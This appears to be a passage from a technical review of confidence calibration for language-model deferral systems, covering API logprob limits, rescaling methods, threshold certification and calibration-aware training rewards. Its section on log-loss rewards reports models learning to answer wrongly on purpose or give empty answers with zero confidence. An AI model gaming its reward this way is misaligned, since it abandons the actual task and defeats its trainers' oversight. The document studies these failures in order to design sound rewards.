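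According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return logprobs only when the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before answering, is "none". Requests for logprobs at any other setting, or from older models such as GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, return an error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists reasoning effort settings from "low" to "max", with no "none". A reseller's guide, CometAPI's *GPT-6 Astra at a Glance*, reports that OpenAI tells developers to remove the parameter that requests alternative tokens and their probabilities, because the model doesn't support it.

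With GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, a developer therefore has to choose between reasoning and token probabilities. Raising the reasoning effort removes token probabilities, but it may improve stated confidence, which Yoon and colleagues found was more accurate with reasoning. A threshold based on GPT-4o's token probabilities will need a replacement by January 14, 2027, which OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* lists as the shutdown date for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

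Documented support can also fail in practice. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, developers reported that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of each token they wrote, but that asking for two or more alternatives per token caused a server error. One developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but requests to GPT-5.4 mini still failed. A system that averages the probabilities of the written tokens would have kept working, but one that measures the gap between the two most likely tokens, as Kotte's photo-management cascade did, would have lost its signal. The safe default is to defer any case without a score.

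When token probabilities are missing, the team can still use stated confidence, a model as judge, a text classifier or sample agreement, all of which need only text. Sample agreement was the most informative signal in the comparisons by Ghosh and colleagues and by Pishehvar and colleagues, but it multiplies the cost of every case. According to OpenAI's reference page, developers can get up to 128 answers from one request, and they pay for the tokens in all of them. On GPT-5.4, they can adjust the randomness of the samples only if they turn reasoning off.

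### How the prompt changes the score

The probability of an answer's tokens depends on the text before them, so the same answer can get different scores. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured how much this matters across 20 combinations of five instruction-tuned models and four question-answering datasets. Each model gave its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. Kim and Kang then kept the answers, stated confidence and grades fixed, and read each answer's token probability in different contexts, including the original prompt and the bare question followed by "Answer:".

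| Signal | ECE | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 | 0.496 |
| Token probability, original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 | 0.392 |
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 | 0.444 |

Token probability ranked the answers worse than stated confidence did when it was measured after the bare question, but better when it was measured after the original prompt. A team comparing the two signals could therefore choose either one, depending on which prompt it used to measure token probability.

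The two ECE figures for token probability are almost equal, but the errors are in opposite directions. After the bare question, the average score was 0.149, and it was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the original prompt, the average was 0.732, and it was above the model's accuracy in all 20. A threshold chosen in one context therefore won't work in the other.

Most of the change came from the instruction. Adding a short instruction to give only a guess, with no request for confidence, raised the average AUROC from 0.549 to about 0.72. An engineer who edits the instructions in a production prompt should recheck the threshold, even if the answers stay the same.

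The simplest precaution is to read token probabilities from the call that produced the answer. Teams sometimes score answers later, in a batch and under a different prompt, and those scores need their own threshold. It is also important to score the model's answer rather than the test set's reference answer. Under the original prompt, substituting the reference answer lowered the average score by 0.458.

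Confidence also depends on who seems to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six instruction-tuned models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, each with one of its four options presented as the answer. The option appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and the model then rated its confidence that it was correct.

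| How the model gave its confidence | Extra confidence in its own reply | Extra ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.158 | 0.098 |
| A percentage | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 0.268 | 0.261 |

The proposed fix is to present the model's answer as if the user had written it when asking for confidence. This takes one more call and no training. The effect varies widely by model, so the threshold has to be reset for each one. When confidence was given as a percentage, the difference was 0.015 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.354 for Qwen3 30B.

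The improvement in ECE may be smaller in a working system. The models rated all four options for every question, so only a quarter of the rated answers were right, and almost anything that lowered confidence would have lowered ECE. A deployed model usually rates only the answer it chose. These models chose the right option on 58% to 83% of the questions, so the same drop in confidence could make some of them underconfident. ECE also doesn't measure whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, so a team should compare the AUROC of the two versions on its own graded answers before adopting this fix.

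### Training a separate predictor

If every available signal ranks answers poorly, a team can train a small predictor on graded answers and leave the main model as it is.

One option is a second language model that reads the question and answer and estimates whether the answer is right. Damani and colleagues used such a classifier for mathematics solutions, and it ranked answers far better than the RLVR-trained model's own token probabilities did. The drawback is having to run another model on every case.

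A linear probe takes much less compute. It multiplies each number in the model's hidden state by a fitted weight and adds up the results. Alves and Vermeersch's probe accepted the most answers at their accuracy target, but the share it accepted fell by two thirds on unfamiliar datasets.

These results come from different models and tasks, so they don't show which predictor is better. Access often determines the choice, because a probe needs the model's internals and a closed model doesn't expose them. The team should also compare a trained predictor with signals that need no training, since an untrained score beat the best text classifier on some of Bouchard's benchmarks.

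Both kinds of predictor depend on the model they were trained for. A probe's weights apply to particular activations inside one network, and a classifier learns which mistakes one model tends to make. Post-training can change both the activations and the mistakes, so both predictors need new graded answers after an update.

### Rescaling the scores

When the signal is a single confidence number, temperature scaling converts it to log-odds, divides by a constant T and converts back. With T = 3, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.82 and 0.95 becomes 0.73. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another.

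The constant that Platt scaling adds is essential for a weak model that always reports high confidence. A confidence above 0.5 has positive log-odds, which stay positive when divided by T, so temperature scaling can never move a score from above 0.5 to below it. If the reported confidence is 0.90 for every answer and only 25% are right, temperature scaling can lower it only to just over 0.50. Platt scaling can subtract 3.3 from the log-odds and reach 0.25.

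Shen found this limit in eight of 22 combinations of model and task. Gemma 3 1B answered 25.5% of grade-school science questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. But the AUROC stayed at 0.516 because neither method changes the order of the scores. After Platt scaling, the average confidence is close to the model's actual accuracy, but the scores give almost no help in telling which answers are correct.

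Rescaling can't separate tied scores either. In the MedQA test by Luo and colleagues, temperature scaling compressed the RLVR model's stated confidence into the range from 0.38 to 0.62. The answers that had all scored 1.00 now all scored 0.62, and their accuracy was still below the target. The operator needs a second signal to divide such a group. One candidate is token probability, which still ranked answers fairly well in Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA test, where the RLVR model's stated confidence ranked them no better than chance.

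Temperature scaling preserves the order of the answers, with one exception. On multiple-choice questions, engineers usually apply the temperature to the model's raw scores for all the options and use the top option's probability as the confidence. After scaling, that probability depends partly on how the remaining probability is divided among the other options. Suppose one question's options have probabilities of 0.61, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.13, and another's have 0.58, 0.40, 0.01 and 0.01. With T = 2, the top probabilities become 0.42 and 0.48, so the second question now ranks above the first. The new order may be better or worse, and engineers need graded answers to find out.

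A fitted temperature is also specific to a model and a task. For Qwen2.5-7B, Shen's best temperature was 0.97 on science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Across the 14 combinations of model and task where temperature scaling could work, the average ECE was 0.157 with a single temperature, 0.155 with one per task, and 0.072 with one per combination. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this poor transfer between domains as the reason for changing the model's training instead.

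### Borrowing the base model's confidence

Recalibration normally needs graded answers, which are expensive when only a doctor or a lawyer can do the grading. DACA, short for disagreement-aware confidence alignment, replaces the grades with the confidence of a base model. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, describe a procedure with these steps:

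1. Collect ungraded multiple-choice questions like those the system will receive.
2. Give each question to the base model and the post-trained model, and record the probability of each option.
3. Keep only the questions on which both models prefer the same option.
4. Find the single temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's, as measured by KL divergence.
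5. Apply that temperature to the post-trained model from then on, without the base model.

The third step matters because the base model's confidence applies to its own answer, which may differ from the post-trained model's. Suppose a question has two options, and the post-trained model prefers A while the base model gives A only 0.30. No temperature can bring the post-trained model's probability for A below 0.50, so the best match is an infinite temperature, which gives both options 0.50. Disagreements like this raise the fitted temperature and make the post-trained model underconfident.

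The table gives the average ECE over the 57 subjects in MMLU.

| Model | Before | DACA, no grades | Temperature scaling with grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

DACA roughly matched ordinary temperature scaling, but the comparison favoured DACA because each subject had few graded answers. With a few hundred graded answers, temperature scaling might have done better.

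The base model can be unrelated to the post-trained model. GPT-4o has no public base model, so the experiment used three small ones from other developers. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.212 to between 0.070 and 0.080. The method still needs the post-trained model's probabilities for every option, which rules out models that return only text.

The same paper tested a series of models based on Llama-3.1-8B after each stage of post-training. ECE on MedMCQA was 0.149 after SFT, 0.251 after DPO and 0.252 after RLVR, so most of the increase after SFT came from DPO. DACA, which adjusts a single temperature, reduced ECE to between 0.046 and 0.060 at all three stages.

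Discarding disagreements can waste much of the data. *SupportCal* (2026) reports that base and post-trained models typically disagreed on 28.9% of MedMCQA questions and 46.7% of MathQA questions. Adding disagreements back lowered ECE until roughly 40% to 60% of them were included, and adding more raised it again. When each disagreement had its own weight, ECE kept falling until all of them were included.

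A successor to DACA, *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses the disagreements differently. It converts the hidden state at each layer into a prediction and compares the base model's predictions with the post-trained model's. When the two models gave the same answer, their predictions stayed similar from layer to layer, and the post-trained model was simply more confident at the end. When they gave different answers, their predictions split sharply at a layer partway through.

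The Dual-Align method finds the layer where the base and post-trained models' predictions diverge most abruptly. It then measures how evenly the post-trained model's support for its answer is spread over the remaining layers. Post-trained models with extreme confidence tended to have an abnormally uneven spread. Dual-Align looks for a temperature that makes this spread resemble the base model's and also brings the two models' final probabilities closer together. It gives more weight to matching the spread on questions where the two models diverge more abruptly.

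| Model | ECE before | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature scaling with grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

In this comparison on MMLU, Dual-Align did clearly better than DACA and came close to temperature scaling using graded answers. But searching for the right layer may be unnecessary. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, always starting three quarters of the way through the network gave an ECE of 0.028, about the same as the full method.

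Both methods take only a single temperature from the base model. This restores the scale of the scores but doesn't identify which questions the base model had low confidence on. If post-training has ranked confident errors above right answers, that ranking will mostly remain.

In DACA's selective prediction results, the accepted answers were more accurate after calibration than before at every threshold from 0.55 to 0.95. But a higher temperature lowers the scores, so fewer answers pass the same threshold, and raising the threshold on the original scores could have much the same effect. Comparing accuracy at equal coverage would show whether calibration improved the selection of answers or only made the threshold stricter. To recover the base model's ordering, a system would have to run that model on every case and use its confidence as an additional signal.

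### Certifying a threshold

A threshold can look safe on a few hundred graded cases by chance. Suppose an insurer grades 299 claims that its system would have paid automatically and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^299, or 4.95%, and a higher error rate would make it even lower. The insurer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the error rate among automatic payments is below 1%. With 298 claims, the chance would be just over 5%, so 299 is the minimum.

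The Clopper–Pearson bound extends this reasoning to samples that contain errors. It is the highest true error rate at which a sample would still have a 5% chance of containing the observed number of errors or fewer. The table shows how many accepted cases an operator has to grade to support a given error-rate limit at 95% confidence.

| Errors found | Accepted cases needed for a limit of 5% | Accepted cases needed for a limit of 1% |
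|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

Only accepted files count toward the 299. If the threshold accepts a quarter of all files, the insurer has to grade about 1,200 to reach that number, unless it samples only from accepted files.

The calculation also assumes that the operator chose the threshold before looking at the errors. Trying several thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck. Shen's procedure corrects for this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of a mistake by the number of thresholds tried. With 20 thresholds, a limit of 1% requires 597 accepted cases without an error. Alternatively, the operator can choose the threshold on one set of graded cases and test it once on another. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds a rule for this approach: if no threshold meets the requirements,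 the system doesn't qualify for automatic processing, and the operator must not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

Shen applied the procedure to the stated confidence of 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 200 calibration questions for each of two tasks. With selective risk limited to 20%, only three of the 22 model-task pairs received a certificate.

| Model and task | Error rate without deferral | Certified coverage | Selective risk in the test |
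|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, science questions | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science questions | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

In the first two rows, the models were already accurate enough, and their stated confidence contributed little. The third row is the only one where deferral brought the error rate from above the limit to within it.

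None of the combinations received a certificate for a 10% limit, partly because 200 questions are too few. Qwen2.5-14B got 8.2% of the science questions wrong. At that rate, 200 questions would contain about 16 errors, which gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 12%, even before correcting for trying several thresholds. Failing to get a certificate therefore doesn't prove that a system is unsafe. For example, Gemma 3 12B received no certificate for the 20% limit, although it got only 10.8% of the science questions wrong.

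Conformal risk control instead limits the average share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong. With 500 calibration cases and a 5% target, the operator picks the lowest threshold at which the number of accepted errors, plus one, is at most 5% of 501, which allows 24 accepted errors. The average is over possible calibration sets, so the threshold chosen from one set can produce a share above 5%.

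This quantity differs from selective risk, which is the error rate among accepted answers. If the system accepts 200 of the 500 cases and gets 24 of them wrong, accepted errors make up only 4.8% of all cases, but 12% of the accepted answers are wrong. An insurer that requires 95% accuracy among automatic payments needs to limit selective risk, because a 5% limit on accepted errors as a share of all cases would allow this 12% error rate.

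*RouteNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) used conformal thresholds in a cascade of four models for finance, customer service and legal tasks. With 500 calibration cases for each task and model, the measured violation rate was 4.2% (95% confidence interval 2.5% to 6.6%), against a target of 5%. The paper recommends using the thresholds as a starting point and monitoring them in production.

The method as described doesn't support the paper's stated guarantee. The rule sets each threshold so that about 95% of correct answers pass, which limits unnecessary escalations but doesn't limit errors. If the uncertainty score were uninformative, about 95% of wrong answers would pass too. For a model that is wrong on 20% of cases, accepted errors would make up 19% of all cases. The 4.2% is a useful measurement of one system, but a team that copies the rule as written can't count on staying below 5%.

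### When the guarantee ends

Every certificate assumes that future cases come from the same source as the calibration cases and that the model and prompt stay the same. A change in the mix of cases can break a certificate even if the model performs as before. Suppose that among accepted claims, 1% of house claims and 10% of car claims are wrong. If car claims make up 5% of accepted claims, the overall error rate is 1.45%. If the insurer then buys a car insurance business and car claims rise to 40% of accepted claims, the overall error rate rises to 4.6%.

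Experiments show the same problem. In RouteNLP's cascade, violations rose from 4.2% to 8.1% when the test cases came from a different domain. Shen chose thresholds on science questions to keep selective risk within 20%, then applied them to TruthfulQA, where all five models exceeded the limit by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Recalibrating on the new task brought Gemma 3 12B to within a percentage point of the limit. Llama 3.1 8B remained about 30 points over because its stated confidence ranked the answers too poorly for any rescaling to help.

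The guarantee also no longer applies when the model is updated, because the certificate is based on the old version's errors and scores. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, post-training raised Mistral-7B's selective risk about sixfold at an unchanged threshold, so a certificate for the base version would not have held for the instruct version.

### Matching the repair to the fault

| Fault | Suitable repair | Data needed | Remaining risk |
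|---|---|---|---|
| The API returns no token probabilities | Sample agreement, stated confidence or a text classifier | Graded answers to compare the signals | Higher cost, or weaker ranking |
| The score changes with the prompt | Read it from the call that produced the answer, and keep the prompt fixed | Graded answers under the production prompt | Any edit to the instructions can move the scores |
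| The model is overconfident in its own answers | Present the answer as the user's when asking for confidence | Graded answers to reset the threshold | Ranking may not improve, and some models may become underconfident |
| Scores are too high but in a good order | A new threshold, temperature scaling or Platt scaling | A few hundred graded answers per model and task | The fit may fail on other tasks |
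| Scores are too high and no grades are available | DACA or Dual-Align | Ungraded multiple-choice questions and a base model; Dual-Align also needs the internal states of both models | Ranking stays almost the same, and the error rate is still unknown |
| Many answers share the top score | A second signal to divide them | Graded answers with both signals | Confident errors may score highly on both |
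| Wrong answers score as high as right ones | A different signal, a probe or a trained classifier | Graded answers, possibly tens of thousands for a probe | Coverage can fall sharply on unfamiliar cases |
| The error rate above the threshold is uncertain | A certified threshold | At least 299 accepted cases without an error for a 1% limit | The certificate ends when the model, prompt or case mix changes |

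## Training a model so that its confidence stays useful

If a model gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence scores, no threshold or rescaling can separate them. A team that controls the model's training can instead make the training objective depend on confidence as well as correctness.

### A reward for accurate confidence

RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, is the extension of RLVR that Damani and colleagues proposed. The model writes an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with it, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

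correctness − (q − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. At 0.2, a right answer earns 0.36 and a wrong one −0.04.

If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right, which gives p². Because p² grows with p, answers that are more likely to be right still have a higher maximum expected reward. If a model can choose between two answers with chances of 0.6 and 0.3 of being right, the maximum is 0.36 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Stating a confidence of 1 in the first answer would lower its expected reward to 0.20.

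The table compares stated confidence after RLVR and RLCR, both starting from the Qwen2.5-7B base model.

| Training data | Test questions | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, RLVR | AUROC, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

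RLCR improved ranking as well as calibration, though ranking improved less in two other models, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. After RLCR training on HotpotQA, both had an AUROC of 0.58 on that dataset, compared with 0.51 and 0.53, respectively, after RLVR.

Most of the gain came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip the analysis, its average HotpotQA response shrank from 249 tokens to 113, and ECE rose only to 0.09.

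Averages over unfamiliar datasets can hide large calibration errors on individual ones. When Luo and colleagues trained their own RLCR model on HotpotQA, it had an ECE of 0.40 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 0.01 for the base model. These models get about 90% of that dataset right, so with an ECE of 0.40 the RLCR model must have been underconfident, with an average confidence of about 0.5. It probably carried over the confidence level that suited HotpotQA, where most of the training questions lacked key information. A confidence threshold of 0.95 would have sent nearly all of its right answers to review.

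### Why log loss can't replace the squared error

Log loss also makes q = p the best confidence to state, so it might seem to work just as well. With log loss in place of the squared error, a model that states its true chance of being right can expect

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

An answer with a 50% chance of being right then earns 0.5 − 0.693, or about −0.19, on average. A surely wrong answer given with a confidence of 0 earns 0. The model therefore earns more by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

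Damani and colleagues proved a general condition for avoiding deliberate errors. At any stated confidence, the reward for correctness must be at least as large as the penalty for a right answer minus the penalty for a wrong one. With squared error, that difference is never more than 1, which equals the reward. With log loss it has no limit, so no finite reward is large enough to rule out deliberate errors, though a larger reward makes them rarer. If the reward were 10 instead of 1, a deliberate error would score higher only when the best answer had less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right.

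In a small experiment, models saw at most five earlier draws and had to predict which of five options would be drawn next. They could also answer "−1", which was never right. The model trained with log loss gave that answer with a confidence of 0 on nearly every question, so its calibration was perfect but its accuracy was zero. The model trained with squared error was right 34.4% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02.

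The same collapse did not happen on HotpotQA, where the log-loss version answered 59.5% of questions correctly and the squared-error version 62.1%. A model doesn't always learn to exploit a flawed incentive. But when Damani and colleagues rewarded an RLVR-trained model only for calibration, its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

### The gradient-conflict objection

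Ma and colleagues object that a combined reward makes accuracy and calibration conflict. Suppose a model is overconfident, but somewhat more confident in its right responses than in its wrong ones. Training for accuracy makes the right responses more likely, which raises average confidence, while training for calibration has to lower it because it is already too high. Ma and colleagues prove that in this case the two gradients (the directions in which each goal would change the model's parameters) have a negative inner product, so a small step toward one goal partly works against the other.

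The proof treats accuracy as fixed when it calculates the calibration gradient, but changes in accuracy also affect calibration. Suppose a model writes a right response with confidence 0.9 half the time and a wrong one with confidence 0.7 the other half. Its average confidence is 0.80 and its accuracy is 0.50, a gap of 0.30. If training raises the share of right responses to 60%, average confidence rises to 0.82 and accuracy to 0.60, so the gap shrinks to 0.22. Moving probability from a wrong response to a right one raises accuracy by the full amount moved, but raises average confidence by only a fraction of it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that higher accuracy makes calibration worse. It also doesn't contradict the RLCR proof, which identifies the best possible behaviour, not the path that training takes.

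A combined reward can still interfere with learning in practice. Suppose eight responses to a question are all correct, seven with a stated confidence of 0.9 and one with 0.2. Under RLCR, the seven each receive a reward of 0.99 and the eighth receives 0.36, which is below the group's average of 0.91. Training then makes every token of the eighth response less likely, including the correct reasoning, even though only its stated confidence was inaccurate.

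DCPO, or decoupled calibration policy optimization, is the method that Ma and colleagues designed to avoid this. The model writes its reasoning and answer first and its confidence last. The reasoning and answer tokens get the usual right-or-wrong reward, while the confidence tokens get a separate one:

−|q − target|.

The target is a weighted average of the accuracy of the group of responses and the correctness of the individual response. If six of eight responses are right and the two parts have equal weight, the target is 0.875 for a right response and 0.375 for a wrong one. The group's accuracy varies less from sample to sample than a single right-or-wrong result, which makes training more stable. Including the individual result trains the model to separate its right responses from its wrong ones.

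This reward lacks the guarantee that RLCR's has, because it uses absolute error, which is not a strictly proper scoring rule. Ma and colleagues prove that under a strictly proper rule, a model scores best on average only when its stated confidence equals its true accuracy. If the model in the example can't tell which of its eight responses are right, stating 0.875 every time gives an average error of 0.125, while stating its true accuracy of 0.75 gives 0.1875. The reward therefore favours confidence that is somewhat too extreme.

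The experiments support separate rewards nonetheless. Qwen3-8B trained with DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128 over five mathematics benchmarks. Without the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. On MATH500, the largest of the five, DCPO and RLCR had nearly the same ECE (0.049 and 0.051), but DCPO ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.78.

Damani and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. They applied a calibration reward only to the analysis and confidence tokens of a finished RLVR model. Accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE on HotpotQA fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suspect that the RLVR model was a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers help each other. DCPO trains both skills at once and uses the group's accuracy, so the two results don't contradict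 each other, but they suggest that adding confidence training after RLVR may not restore the ranking.

### How much accuracy the calibration reward costs

The two papers give different impressions of how RLCR affects accuracy. The table shows accuracy after each kind of training. The code row averages three benchmarks.

| Study and test | RLVR | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | |
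| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | |
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics, RLVR model answers only | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics, RLVR model also states confidence | 57.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
| Ma and colleagues, code | 51.4% | 48.2% | 51.5% |

On mathematics, Ma and colleagues found that their model was about four points less accurate than the RLVR model when the RLVR model only had to answer. When the RLVR model also had to state its confidence, its accuracy fell by three points, narrowing the gap to about one. Damani and colleagues avoided this drop by asking the RLVR model for its confidence after it had answered, and an operator could do the same. The prompt therefore doesn't fully explain why the papers disagree.

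Question difficulty may explain more. Under RLVR, raising the chance of a right answer from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.10 to the expected reward, the same as raising it from 0.8 to 0.9. Under RLCR, with accurate confidence, the same changes add 0.03 and 0.17. Compared with RLVR, RLCR therefore gives the model less incentive to improve on hard questions and more on easier ones. In Ma and colleagues' results, RLCR scored below the confidence-stating RLVR model only on AIME24, by 7 points, and AIME25, by 4. It scored higher on the three easier benchmarks. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so this pattern is weak evidence at best.

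The choice of algorithm may also matter. Bereket and Leskovec showed that GRPO's division by the standard deviation can push stated probabilities toward 0 or 1. Damani and colleagues removed the division. The version of GRPO that Ma and colleagues describe includes it, and their RLCR model's confidence bunched at extreme values. A team that tries RLCR should leave the division out and measure accuracy on its hardest cases separately.

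### Rewarding the ranking directly

RLSR, or reinforcement learning for selection reward, uses only the order of the confidence scores, not their values. Luo and colleagues derived it from AURC, the average selective risk over all coverage levels. Suppose a system has four answers and accepts them one at a time as coverage rises, starting with the most confident. That answer makes up all of the first accepted set, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth, so its weight is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08. The other three have weights of 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25. Under RLSR, a right answer earns its weight and a wrong answer loses it, so the penalty for a wrong answer is about eight times as large for the most confident answer as for the least confident.

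AURC penalises errors but does not reward right answers. The signed version has the same optimal ranking but also rewards a model for being more confident when it is right. In a comparison on 6,000 training questions, the signed version produced a wider gap between confidence on right and wrong answers.

The ranking includes responses to different questions, as it would in a review queue. Luo and colleagues took 32 responses to each of 48 questions, ranked all 1,536 by stated confidence and assigned the weights. GRPO then compared the rewards within each question as usual.

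RLSR gives worse calibration because its reward doesn't depend on whether answers scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 receive the same reward as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the same answers. The reward also creates some pressure toward extreme scores. An answer with weight w and probability p of being right receives an average reward of w × (2p − 1). Moving an answer up the ranking therefore raises the average reward if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right, and moving it down raises the reward if it is less than 50% likely. The increase for a 60% answer is a quarter of the increase for a 90% answer. These incentives are consistent with the earlier results, in which RLSR had a higher ECE than RLCR but let fewer errors past reviewers. If an operator needs probabilities, Platt scaling can correct the scale afterwards.

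The advantage held for a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, where AURC on unfamiliar datasets was 0.38 after RLSR, 0.40 after RLCR and 0.42 after RLVR. It also extended to short Python problems, although neither training set contained code. But the advantage depended on batch size. With 32 questions per batch instead of 48, RLSR's AURC on two unfamiliar mathematics datasets rose from 0.30 to 0.49, well above RLVR's 0.38. Luo and colleagues suspect that smaller batches, which mean more updates, made the model lose some of its mathematical ability. Each run took about 60 hours on four H100 GPUs. RLSR took about as long as RLVR and RLCR because ranking the responses takes almost no time.

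### Semantic-level rewards

Rewards can also use a model's confidence in the meaning of an answer, regardless of wording. Luo and colleagues tested this in both RLSR and RLCR by replacing stated confidence with agreement among sampled responses. During training, each response's confidence score was the share of the 32 responses to the same question that gave the same answer. At test time, the score was the share of eight responses that agreed with the model's main answer.

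| Training | AURC, HotpotQA | AURC, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| RLCR with agreement | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| RLSR with agreement | 0.35 | 0.37 |

RLSR with agreement had the lowest AURC of any version that Luo and colleagues tested, but ordinary RLVR with agreement came close without any change to its reward. It also had a lower AURC than RLSR with stated confidence, which scored 0.44 and 0.41. RLVR had ruined this model's stated confidence, but the model's answers still varied enough for agreement to work. A team that can generate eight responses per case may therefore gain little from changing the training. Training stated confidence makes more sense when the system can generate only one response.

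RLCR with agreement did worse than RLVR, so putting a semantic signal into the reward doesn't improve selection by itself.

### Correcting the reward in preference tuning

RLCR, DCPO and RLSR all need an automatic check of each answer, which most preference tuning lacks. Leng and colleagues developed two methods that use a reward model instead. Both modify PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF.

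**PPO-M** corrects the reward model. Each preference pair has a chosen and a rejected response, and Leng and colleagues attached a random high confidence score to one copy of each and a random low score to another. They then trained an existing reward model with the loss

−log σ(chosen with high − chosen with low) − log σ(rejected with low − rejected with high),

where each term in brackets is a difference between two reward scores and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^−x). The loss is small when the reward model prefers high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones. Because it never compares a chosen response with a rejected one, it can only adjust a reward model that already tells them apart.

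**PPO-C** leaves the reward model alone and corrects its output during training. It removes the stated confidence s from the response, gets a reward r for the rest, and compares r with a running average of recent rewards. The corrected reward is

r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5).

Suppose the running average is 1.0. A response that scores 1.5 has its score raised to 1.9 if it states a confidence of 0.9, or lowered to 1.2 if it states 0.2. A response that scores 0.5 has its score lowered to 0.1 if it states 0.9, or raised to 0.8 if it states 0.2.

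The table shows results for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA when it answered without reasoning first.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.59 |
| PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.58 |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.58 |

Asking for confidence during ordinary PPO made the signal worse because it gave the biased reward model more chances to reward high numbers. PPO-M and PPO-C corrected much of the overconfidence, but usually neither ranked answers better than ordinary PPO did. AUROC often stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 across the six test sets. Exceptions included Mistral-7B on grade-school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, where PPO-M raised AUROC from 0.52 to 0.60. These gains in ECE help a deferral system little more than rescaling would.

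The form of the rewards partly explains this result. PPO-C's correction changes linearly with s, so the model maximizes its reward by stating 1 when it expects a response to score above average and 0 when it expects a below-average score. These scores also come from a reward model, and a fluent wrong answer can score above average. Leng and colleagues also extended the PPO-M loss to DPO, and report lower ECE than with standard DPO and no loss of accuracy.

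### Limiting the margin in DPO

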